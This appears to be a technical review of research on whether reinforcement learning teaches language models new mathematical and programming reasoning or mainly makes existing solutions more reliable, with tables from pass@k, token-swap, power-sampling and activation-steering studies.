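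So RL can teach a model to solve problems that it almost never solved before, if a partial reward leads it close enough to a first success. The test cases graded the whole program, without showing the model which lines were wrong. But this works only if partial progress can be measured and leads toward a full solution, as it may when a program that passes nine tests out of ten needs one small fix. Counting correct lines may not work as a partial reward for proofs, because a proof with nine correct lines may still be missing its central idea.

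### From small tasks to large models

Some of these findings extend beyond toy networks, since most of the experiments used pretrained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. He and colleagues also ran a small test in which a model had to turn requests into calls to software tools. Training on requests that need one call didn't prepare the model well for requests that need several, while training on requests that need several worked for both. This result is useful for choosing training problems, whether or not the underlying skill is new to the model.

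The size of the effects is unlikely to carry over to large models. The researchers chose tasks in which a model lacked a combination of skills and could earn a reward only by learning it. A large model has already seen many combinations in ordinary text, so RL on standard mathematics problems may mostly make familiar methods more reliable. Yuan and colleagues make this point and suggest that it is why studies on standard benchmarks often find no new abilities after RL.

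Mathematics also has no agreed list of individual skills, so nobody can check that a model has them all before RL begins. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an attempt to divide mathematical problem solving into planning, execution and verification. In that study, RL mainly made models more reliable at executing solutions to problems they already knew how to solve, while weak planning limited their performance on less familiar ones.

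Most of the small tasks leave little to plan. The expression func_10(func_14(func_2(x))) already gives the functions and their order, and He and colleagues' problems list the operations one by one. Countdown is closer to mathematics because the model has to choose the operations itself, but a player can try every combination of three or four numbers. For the Olympiad problem about the rotating line, contestants had to think of counting the points on each side, which wasn't on any list of operations.

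## Repeated sampling from models before and after reinforcement learning

Even when researchers don't know what was in a large model's pretraining data, they can still compare the model before and after RL. They usually compare pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, using a large k. If the base model, given enough attempts, solves every problem that the RL-trained model solves, RL may only have made existing solutions more likely.

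Whether a model scores higher before or after RL can depend on the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. After RL, it always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the scores are 5% before RL and 80% after. With 64 attempts, if one correct answer is enough to count a problem as solved, the scores are 96% before RL and 80% after.

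### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, along with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They also tested two RL-trained models with strong AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. For programming and images, they started from instruction-tuned or distilled models, because training a base model directly with RL is unstable on those tasks. They gave each model the same prompt before and after RL, without worked examples.

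The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually moved ahead after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points, or roughly 24 problems, at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

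Yue and colleagues also ran RL themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. These are the results on 821 similar problems that they held back:

| GRPO training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled accuracy and barely reduced coverage. The next 300 raised accuracy by 3 points but reduced coverage by more than 4 points. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, from 26.1% to 42.5%, so some of the later training may have been overfitting.

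Even in these experiments, RL didn't always reduce coverage. Of the six RL algorithms compared, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the held-out problems, and all six exceeded it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that RL adds little coverage than the claim that it always reduces coverage.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. RL seldom samples correct solutions to these problems, and updates for other problems can make those solutions even less likely. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model that shares a fixed set of strategies across all problems. Once strategies specialise, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. If the success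 rate falls on the hardest problems, the pass@k curves cross.

Lucky guesses could also explain a base model's coverage, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning. The base model then had a valid chain for five of six hard problems, excluding one unclear case, and the RL-trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but the programming results support the findings, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

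Distillation had a different effect. The coverage of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of R1 stayed well above that of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can supply reasoning patterns that RL doesn't find. However, the student had learned from a far larger model that had itself been through RL. The result shows that later training can raise a base model's coverage, but it doesn't show that RL is unable to do so.

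### Longer and broader training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments might have covered too few kinds of problem and stopped before real exploration began. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and modified GRPO so that training could continue for much longer. They let unlikely tokens gain probability faster and skipped groups in which every attempt got the same reward. They also used a penalty to keep the model close to a reference copy, which they replaced periodically so that the penalty didn't limit further learning. They reported that prolonged RL enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, especially where the starting model was weak.

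*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later and more detailed test that shares four authors with the ProRL paper, compared ProRL with its starting model question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts each. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL was right on the first attempt 96% of the time and the starting model 12%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other types of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts shown.

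Across 3,404 questions on mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, the first version of ProRL solved 36 that its starting model never solved and failed to solve 163 that the starting model did solve. For the second version, the numbers were 48 and 175.

Some of this turnover is chance. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, a run of 8,192 attempts has a 63% chance of including a success, so two runs of the same model would have different outcomes on that problem nearly half the time. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

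A more serious objection is that these totals leave out the puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection ProRL had trained on, even though the clearest gains appeared there. However, the starting model had often lost credit on these puzzles for writing answers in the wrong format. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more formats, which ProRL's original evaluation had not done. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from better formatting.

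They also trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and another with RL on the same dataset, which compares imitation and RL more fairly than the experiment with R1's student. On Minerva, the RL model solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt, and the SFT model solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 66.9% and the RL model 55.2%. SFT matched or exceeded the base model's coverage on all six sets of problems, while RL fell below it on four.

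### Problems that no attempt solves

Coverage can grow only if RL makes unsolved problems solvable, but GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, since every advantage is then zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains both a success and a failure as

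$$q = 1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

where $p$ is the success rate on the problem. With 16 attempts, $q$ is 1.6% when the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 56% when it succeeds 5% of the time, and almost 100% when it succeeds half the time. A curriculum starts where $q$ is high and, if the skills carry over, raises it on harder problems too.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, built such a curriculum by chaining GSM8K problems. In one example, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so she makes $10. The second problem concerns a wallet that costs ten times that amount, and its answer is used in the third problem as the number of pages in a letter. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct received a reward only for the last answer in a chain. It trained first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five, with 200 training steps at each length.

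| Problems in the chain | Before RL | RL on single problems | RL on chains of five only | Curriculum up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 20.4% | 36.4% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, the curriculum model was still well ahead after 128 attempts, while ordinary RL on GSM8K gave no lasting advantage over the starting model. The curriculum also raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 5.1% to 10.5%, whereas ordinary RL reached 6.9%.

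Motwani and colleagues treat RL's lead at 128 attempts as proof of new abilities. The lead is good evidence that RL can do more than it did in most of Yue and colleagues' tests, and it agrees with the string-function experiments, where RL's lead on deeply nested problems also grew with more attempts. But if the starting model finds a solution once in a thousand attempts, 128 attempts would miss it about 88% of the time. The experiment also doesn't establish that the order of the stages matters. A model trained on all five lengths mixed together scored 12.7% on pairs, much worse than before training, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. Ran-Milo and colleagues got excellent results from an even mixture of easy and hard problems.

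Cai and colleagues combined their curriculum with a little imitation. They sampled 256 attempts at each training problem to find those that the model solved rarely or never. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. They fine-tuned the model on those solutions, then ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while standard RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases, and the curriculum models solved 226 of these. The curriculum models also failed to solve 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

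The experiment has no version with the teacher's solutions but without RL, so it can't show which of the two expanded coverage. Some starting scores are also implausibly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that other researchers trust to check competition solutions, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. A length limit or an unsuitable prompt may have lowered its scores, in which case part of the improvement could come from restoring abilities the model already had. The result is better evidence for mixing a few demonstrations into RL than for RL alone.

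### Twenty steps at 10% and at 95%

Part of the dispute would remain even with perfect measurements. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a base model gets each step right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves the problem on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion attempts per second. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem in $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of its attempts.

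This is a new ability for anyone who wants the problem solved, although the base model could already do each step. With a checker that approved or rejected each step, the base model would need about ten tries per step, or about 200 for all 20 steps. After RL, the model can solve the problem without the checker.

Pass@k draws a line between a new ability and a more reliable old one, but where the line falls depends on the length of the problem and the number of attempts:

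| Success per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in $10^{20}$ | Practically never |
| 50% | 1 in about a million | 0.1% |
| 75% | 1 in about 315 | 96% |
| 95% | 36% | Practically always |

With 1,024 attempts, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 95% would look like a new ability, while raising it from 75% to 95% would look like better use of an existing one, even though the model may have learned the same kind of thing in both cases. Asking whether the base model could produce the solution doesn't help either. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model normally gives every possible sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so in that sense it could already produce any solution.

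It seems most accurate to call the whole solution new, even though the model already knew its steps. In this example, the model learned the steps by imitation, and RL made them reliable enough to use together. RL on the full problem couldn't have done this, because no attempt would earn a reward. A curriculum could begin with a one-step version, since 81% of groups of 16 attempts would include at least one success.

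Real steps aren't independent, however. Before RL, Motwani and colleagues' model solved 82.8% of single problems. If success on each problem were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of pairs, but it solved only 35.1%. Carrying a result into the next problem seems to be a separate skill, and practice on single problems barely improved it. The curriculum therefore taught more than how to perform the same steps more reliably. The example also assumes, like Bu and colleagues' proof, that the base model takes every necessary step fairly often.

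### Guessed answers and the choice of k

Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would solve a problem 64% of the time within 1,024 attempts and almost always within 8,192. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL solved 83.3% of AIME 2024 problems within 8,192 attempts, while its starting model solved 93.3%. Models don't guess uniformly, but this gap is still weak evidence that RL reduced reasoning ability, because guessing could account for some of it. They also found that RL made final answers less varied, which means fewer distinct guesses. The gap on Minerva is stronger evidence, because many of its answers are free-form and so harder to guess.

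In an extreme case from *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025), the starting model solved every problem in a probability set at least once in 8,192 attempts. The answers to these problems took only 30 different values. Dragoi and colleagues propose counting the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. On altered versions of five kinds of mathematics problem, the model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts before RL and 22.7% after GRPO. At a threshold of four fifths, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%. These scores describe reliability well, but they can't show whether the model had rare solutions before RL, because they exclude rare solutions by design.

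Another approach is to count an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are right. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, did this for the RL-trained DAPO-32B and its base model, using DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B to check each chain of thought several times. The base model caught up with DAPO-32B when only answers were judged. When the reasoning also had to be right, DAPO-32B stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. It showed little advantage on easier problems and none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to the difference between its physics questions and the training problems.

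This result conflicts less than it seems with Yue and colleagues' reading of the AIME solutions, because they read solutions to only a handful of problems, from smaller models. The automatic checker also required complete reasoning, so it may have rejected sound but terse solutions from the base model. Still, the result makes AIME a poor benchmark for detecting coverage lost to RL.

Researchers also disagree about how many attempts to use. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends between 2 and 32, since larger numbers give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer. That range suits comparing models for practical use. Testing whether a model could already reach a solution before RL takes many more attempts, preferably on problems where guessing doesn't work. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement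 Learning?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter base model failed 29 GSM8K problems when it always chose the most likely next token, and solved them after RL. With sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

### Small models and short runs

Results from 2026 are still mixed. *What Broke & Why* reports that RL on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, a drop that would equal one problem on a 30-problem test. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with a method called *INFUSER* (2026) outperformed its base model at up to 128 attempts on four sets of mathematics problems, but on a test of general reasoning the base model overtook it at only four attempts.

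The clearest gain comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With 256 attempts, the model solved 96.3% of the test problems after RL and 85.7% before it. It solved 33 problems only after RL and one only before. The model did worse with 256 attempts before RL than with eight attempts after it. But it had already been through SFT before RL, so the result doesn't show what the base model could have done.

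All the models in these comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. Many of the RL runs were short. Yue and colleagues' longest GRPO run used about 460,000 attempts, while R1-Zero, with 671 billion parameters, trained on about 5.3 million. Even the R1-Zero run is old by late 2026. Larger models may start with a greater number of rare solutions for RL to find, and longer runs leave more time to build on them. But more training of the same kind won't necessarily help, since coverage kept falling in Yue and colleagues' run. ProRL and the curriculum studies changed the range or order of problems as well as the amount of training.

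## Token swaps and measurements inside the model

Pass@k counts right answers, so it can't show how RL changed the responses. Other researchers run a base model and its RL-trained version on the same text and record where the two would produce different tokens, or they compare the activity inside the two networks. They then change the base model in one specific way and measure how much of RL's improvement this recovers. If RL raises accuracy from 10% to 20% and a change to the base model raises it from 10% to 15%, that change recovers half of the gain.

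### Borrowing one token in 25

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained with GRPO, without SFT first. They tested both on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each and a limit of 8,192 tokens. RL raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then used both models to generate a single text. At each step, if the models' most likely next tokens differed, the software used the RL model's token. Otherwise, it sampled a token from the base model. The base model supplied about 96% of the tokens, yet accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of RL's gain (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the mixture did as well as the RL model, and for two other pairs of models, based on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, it recovered 88.6% and 86.5% of the gain.

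The borrowed tokens strongly affected the rest of the response, because the base model had to continue from each one. Average response length grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, nearly as long as the RL model's responses. At 4%, about 250 tokens per response were borrowed.

The high recovery is less surprising than it looks, because the two models had the same first choice wherever the software didn't borrow a token. If the base model had always written its first choice instead of sampling, the mixture would have reproduced exactly what the RL model writes under greedy decoding. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used greedy decoding with four other pairs of models, so the mixture necessarily matched the RL model's accuracy every time.

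In Akgül and colleagues' tests, RL replaced the base model's top-ranked token with another of its top five at only 1% to 4% of positions, usually with the second- or third-ranked token. It promoted a token from outside the top five at no more than 0.12% of positions. The changes were concentrated where the base model's probability was spread over several tokens.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, swapped tokens in both directions, using Qwen2.5-32B and two RL-trained versions of it. One used GRPO. The other used DAPO, a variant that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster and has no penalty for drifting from the base model. The software swapped tokens only where the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. These are the results on AIME 2024:

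| RL method | Direction of the swap | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | RL tokens into base responses | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| GRPO | Base tokens into RL responses | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | RL tokens into base responses | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base tokens into RL responses | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

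They also limited the number of swaps and let the original model finish the response alone. Accuracy changed gradually as the limit rose, so the gain didn't depend on one decisive token. By the same measure, SFT changed the base model's probabilities at many more positions throughout the response.

### What a few tokens can carry

Akgül and colleagues conclude that RL selects among options the base model already has and doesn't teach new abilities. The first claim is well supported, because nearly every token that RL favoured was already a plausible continuation that the base model had learned from text. This fits the view that a model learns its options by imitation and credit assignment selects among them.

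The second half doesn't follow, because the number of changed tokens doesn't measure how hard it was to find the right ones. As in the earlier example with 20 steps, a base model may have the right option among its top two at every uncertain point and still almost never make all the right choices in one attempt. Similarly, a strong chess player could greatly improve a weaker player's results by suggesting a few moves per game, even if the weaker player had considered all of them, because the skill is in knowing which to play.

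The models are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and a larger model with a longer RL run may move further from its base. There is some evidence for this in the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B. The DAPO version, which was much more accurate, needed twice the share of borrowed tokens. Where it differed clearly from the base model, about 5% of its top-ranked tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model. For the GRPO version, that share was nearly zero. Meng and colleagues suggest that raising such unlikely tokens to the top rank, though rare, may matter for reasoning.

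Finding the right choices can be cheap. Akgül and colleagues sampled 20 attempts at each of 150 problems from a base model and kept 50 problems with both right and wrong attempts. They trained a small add-on to the model on those 1,000 attempts, mainly adjusting its predictions at tokens where the base model had been unsure. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two public RL-trained versions scored 41.0% and 48.5%. Training the add-on cost about $5, compared with an estimated $600 and $6,300 for the RL runs.

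Akgül and colleagues' method makes tokens from successful attempts more likely and tokens from failed attempts less likely, using the same advantages as GRPO, although they call it free of RL. It differs from GRPO mainly in leaving out the repeated sampling. The result therefore shows that credit assignment can take little compute, not that a model can do without it. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B only on the successful attempts, its score on MATH-500 rose from 29.8% to 39.8%. With the failures included, it reached 50.2%. Learning from failures therefore accounted for about half of the gain, which agrees with the comparison of GRPO and rejection fine-tuning on the letter-expansion task.

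Some of these gains may come from better formatting. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored lower on MATH-500 than the untrained 7-billion-parameter one (54.8% against 58.6%), which suggests that the test prompt didn't suit the base models.

### "Alright" and "Wait"

All 1,920 mixed responses in Zhang and colleagues' experiment began with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening. When the researchers forced the base model to start with that word and let it generate the rest, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of RL's gain. The 35% is rough because the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, and forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%.

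*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) traces such cues to the text that models learn from. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in the data for mid-training, a late stage of training on text. Starting a response with "Chicken" then led the model to reason. The model had learned by imitation what kind of text follows a given opening, and RL makes the useful openings more likely. Wang and Zhou found something similar when they changed PaLM-2 Large's first token. Fixed openings made the base models in the "chicken" study competitive with RL-trained ones on mathematics and programming. On AIME, starting with "Alright" accounted for less than half of the gain from RL, perhaps because the problems are harder.

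Zhang and colleagues tested several other changes to the base model:

| Change to the base model's responses | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's first choice where the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Use the RL model's first choice where the models disagree | 18.4% |
| Force "Wait" at set places | 4.5% |
| Force the prefix "Re" at set places | 4.3% |
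| Force both | 2.3% |
| Make "Re" more likely without forcing it | 8.5% |

The third change tests whether the base model only needed to stop choosing at random at uncertain points. Removing the randomness there helped a little, but using the RL model's choices helped much more. After the same opening, the later tokens borrowed from the RL model added 5.2 points, more than half of RL's gain.

The RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, but every rule that forced the base model to write it hurt performance. One rule inserted "Wait" whenever the base model started a section heading right after a formula. Another inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. A fixed rule interrupts the reasoning whether or not there is anything to check. Zhang and colleagues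 suggest that RL may improve how well a model detects that its reasoning has gone wrong. They didn't test a learned rule for when to insert the word.

Another analysis covered 38 correct mixed responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. These responses contained 9,099 borrowed tokens that changed the text. Three quarters looked like ordinary rewording, while openings, pauses and "Re" made up only 2.6%. In one response, the base model had added 404 and 405 to get 809, and a borrowed "Wait" led it to check for double counting. The experiment doesn't separate the changes that mattered from harmless rewording.

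Borrowing tokens also preserved some of the variety that RL removes. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, the RL model 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. The mixture's lead over the base model could be chance, and lucky guesses may explain part of its lead over the RL model, because its answers were more varied. Still, this suggests that the choices that raise accuracy don't require the full loss of variety at issue in the dispute over pass@k.

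### Sharpening the base model without training

If RL only made a base model's likely solutions even likelier, software could do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, propose a method called power sampling. It raises the probability of each complete response $y$ to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

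With $\alpha = 4$, the value they used, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

A common setting called temperature also sharpens probabilities, but it does so one token at a time, with different results. Suppose the first token A leads to one response with probability 0.4, while B leads to three responses with probability 0.2 each. With $\alpha = 2$, sharpening only the first token gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, which favours B. Sharpening whole responses gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, which favours A, the token that leads to the most likely response.

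The sum in the formula covers every possible response, so nobody can compute it. Karan and Du approximate the distribution with a standard statistical method, Metropolis–Hastings. The method generates a block of text, picks a random earlier point and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule that needs only their relative probabilities. It repeats the rewriting step ten times before adding another block. The process generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but it needs no training or checker.

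These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with a version trained with GRPO on mathematics:

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 27.8% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 38.9% | 57.3% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 39.9% | 53.7% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and science and beat it on programming. But sampling at low temperature alone gave two thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH-500, so much of that gain came just from removing the noise in ordinary sampling.

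Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a baseline that already used a fairly low temperature. On MATH-500, power sampling improved all three of their base models, but only by 2.4 to 3.5 points, or 18% to 27% of RL's gain. On AIME it didn't help consistently:

| Model and test | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
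| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

The likely reason is that power sampling favours responses to which the base model gives high probability, whether or not they are correct. Qwen3-4B-Base is right 71% of the time on MATH-500, so its probable responses there are usually correct, but it is right only 10% of the time on AIME. During RL, a checker showed which attempts were correct, so training could favour a less probable choice that worked. This is some of the better evidence that the reward does more than sharpen the base model's distribution.

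Power sampling might do better on AIME with other settings. Zhang and colleagues kept Karan and Du's 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block but raised the limit on response length, so each block could be almost three times as long. The share of AIME responses that ended in repetition also rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) suggests that more rewriting might not fix such problems, because a closer approximation to the power distribution exposed bad behaviour that did not appear with cruder ones. It also found that sharpening helps only when the base model already suits the task, and that choosing the best of several ordinary samples often works just as well.

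### Switching on kinds of reasoning step

A borrowed token gives the base model part of the answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026, first version 2025) instead gave the model a signal about what kind of step to take next. Their method works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it reads a token.

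They first sorted the trained model's reasoning into kinds of step. They averaged its activations over each sentence and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the averages, which is a network that has to describe each pattern using only a few components from a limited set. When the set had 5 to 15 components, each component came to represent a kind of step, which another language model then named by reading example sentences. They had in mind operations such as checking a result, backtracking and setting a subgoal.

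For each kind of step, they then looked for a direction in the base model's activations that would make it take that kind of step. They ran both models on the trained model's text and found the places where the two models predicted different next tokens. They adjusted the direction until adding it to the base model's activations made the trained model's token more likely.

Finally, they combined the two models on new problems. The base model wrote the text. Where the trained model would have written something else, the software identified the kind of step from the trained model's activations and added the matching direction to the base model's. The base model still chose the token itself. These are the shares of the gap between the base and trained models that the combination recovered:

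| Trained model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RL | 71% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL | 88% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 94% | 60% |
| R1 student, 1.5B | Distillation | −3% | 6% |
| R1 student, 14B | Distillation | 22% | 18% |
| R1 student, 32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT on traces, then RL | 29% | 14% |

Averaged over three sets of problems, recovery was about 76% for the four RL-trained models and 11% for the five distilled from traces. In the RL pairs, the software intervened at only 5% to 12% of tokens. When it used a random kind of step instead of the right one, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two pairs tested. Random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without intervention. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning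 steps it already has, while distillation also changes the steps.

The comparison is best controlled at 32 billion parameters, where the RL-trained model and the model distilled from R1 started from the same base and scored similarly on MATH-500 (95.8% and 97.5%). At 1.5 billion, the two started from different base models, although the gap to close averaged about 22 points for both. Recovery rose with the size of the distilled model, perhaps because larger base models can already produce more of the teacher's steps.

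Low recovery doesn't necessarily mean that training added new reasoning, though. SFT changes wording throughout a response, and a handful of directions may be too few to reproduce a new style. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right directions. Like the token swaps, the combination also uses the trained model at every step. Being good at hard problems may mostly require knowing when to check or backtrack, and here that timing still comes from the RL-trained model.

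Other measurements inside models support the same conclusion. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that base models already contain a direction for backtracking. It also describes a study of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in the text. In that study, SFT and distillation produced many new heads that contribute to reasoning, while GRPO activated far fewer.

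### Fewer wrong paths or more right ones

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, studied whole responses. They sampled 256 attempts per problem from each model, grouped attempts with similar text, and counted the groups among right and wrong answers. These are the average numbers of groups per problem for models with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Model | AIME 2024, right | AIME 2024, wrong | AIME 2025, right | AIME 2025, wrong |
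|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.4 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 97.1 |
| After RL | 3.3 | 46.1 | 2.3 | 41.1 |
| After distillation from R1 | 22.2 | 82.2 | 14.4 | 67.2 |
| After distillation, then RL | 22.5 | 22.6 | 7.0 | 16.5 |

RL removed about half of the wrong paths and some of the right ones. Distillation added many right paths but left most of the wrong ones, and RL afterward reduced those. This helps explain why developers usually put SFT before RL.

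The groups reflect wording as well as method, and a model that is right more often has more chances to produce different correct answers. Both effects could inflate the numbers for distillation, but they make the RL result more striking, because the RL-trained model was right more often and still had fewer correct paths.

Matsutani and colleagues also sorted individual sentences into 2,000 groups and ranked the groups by how often each model used them. After RL, use fell about 2.5 times as steeply as before from the most common groups to the rarest. After SFT, it fell about a third as steeply as before. RL therefore concentrated the reasoning in fewer kinds of steps, while SFT spread it over more.

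The models had different training data, and only the distilled one learned from R1's traces, so the training method alone doesn't explain these differences. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that RL changes how often a model uses each strategy. It proves, for a simplified model, that such changes can widen or narrow the range of problems solved within a fixed number of attempts. RL can therefore increase this range even if it only selects among strategies the model already has.

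## Whether it matters which steps get the credit

RL seems to change which token a model ranks first at only a few percent of positions, yet GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In a solution of 10,000 tokens, the tokens that state the key idea get the same advantage as every comma. If credit assignment is what RL adds to imitation, it is surprising that such a crude form of it works.

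One reason is that equal advantages don't have equal effects. A model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising the score of a token with probability $\pi$ raises its log-probability at a rate of $1-\pi$, so the rate is 50 times as high for a token with probability 0.5 as for one with probability 0.99. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) use this factor in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* to measure how much each token contributes to learning. Many tokens in a solution are nearly certain given the text before them, so a reward or penalty barely changes their probabilities.

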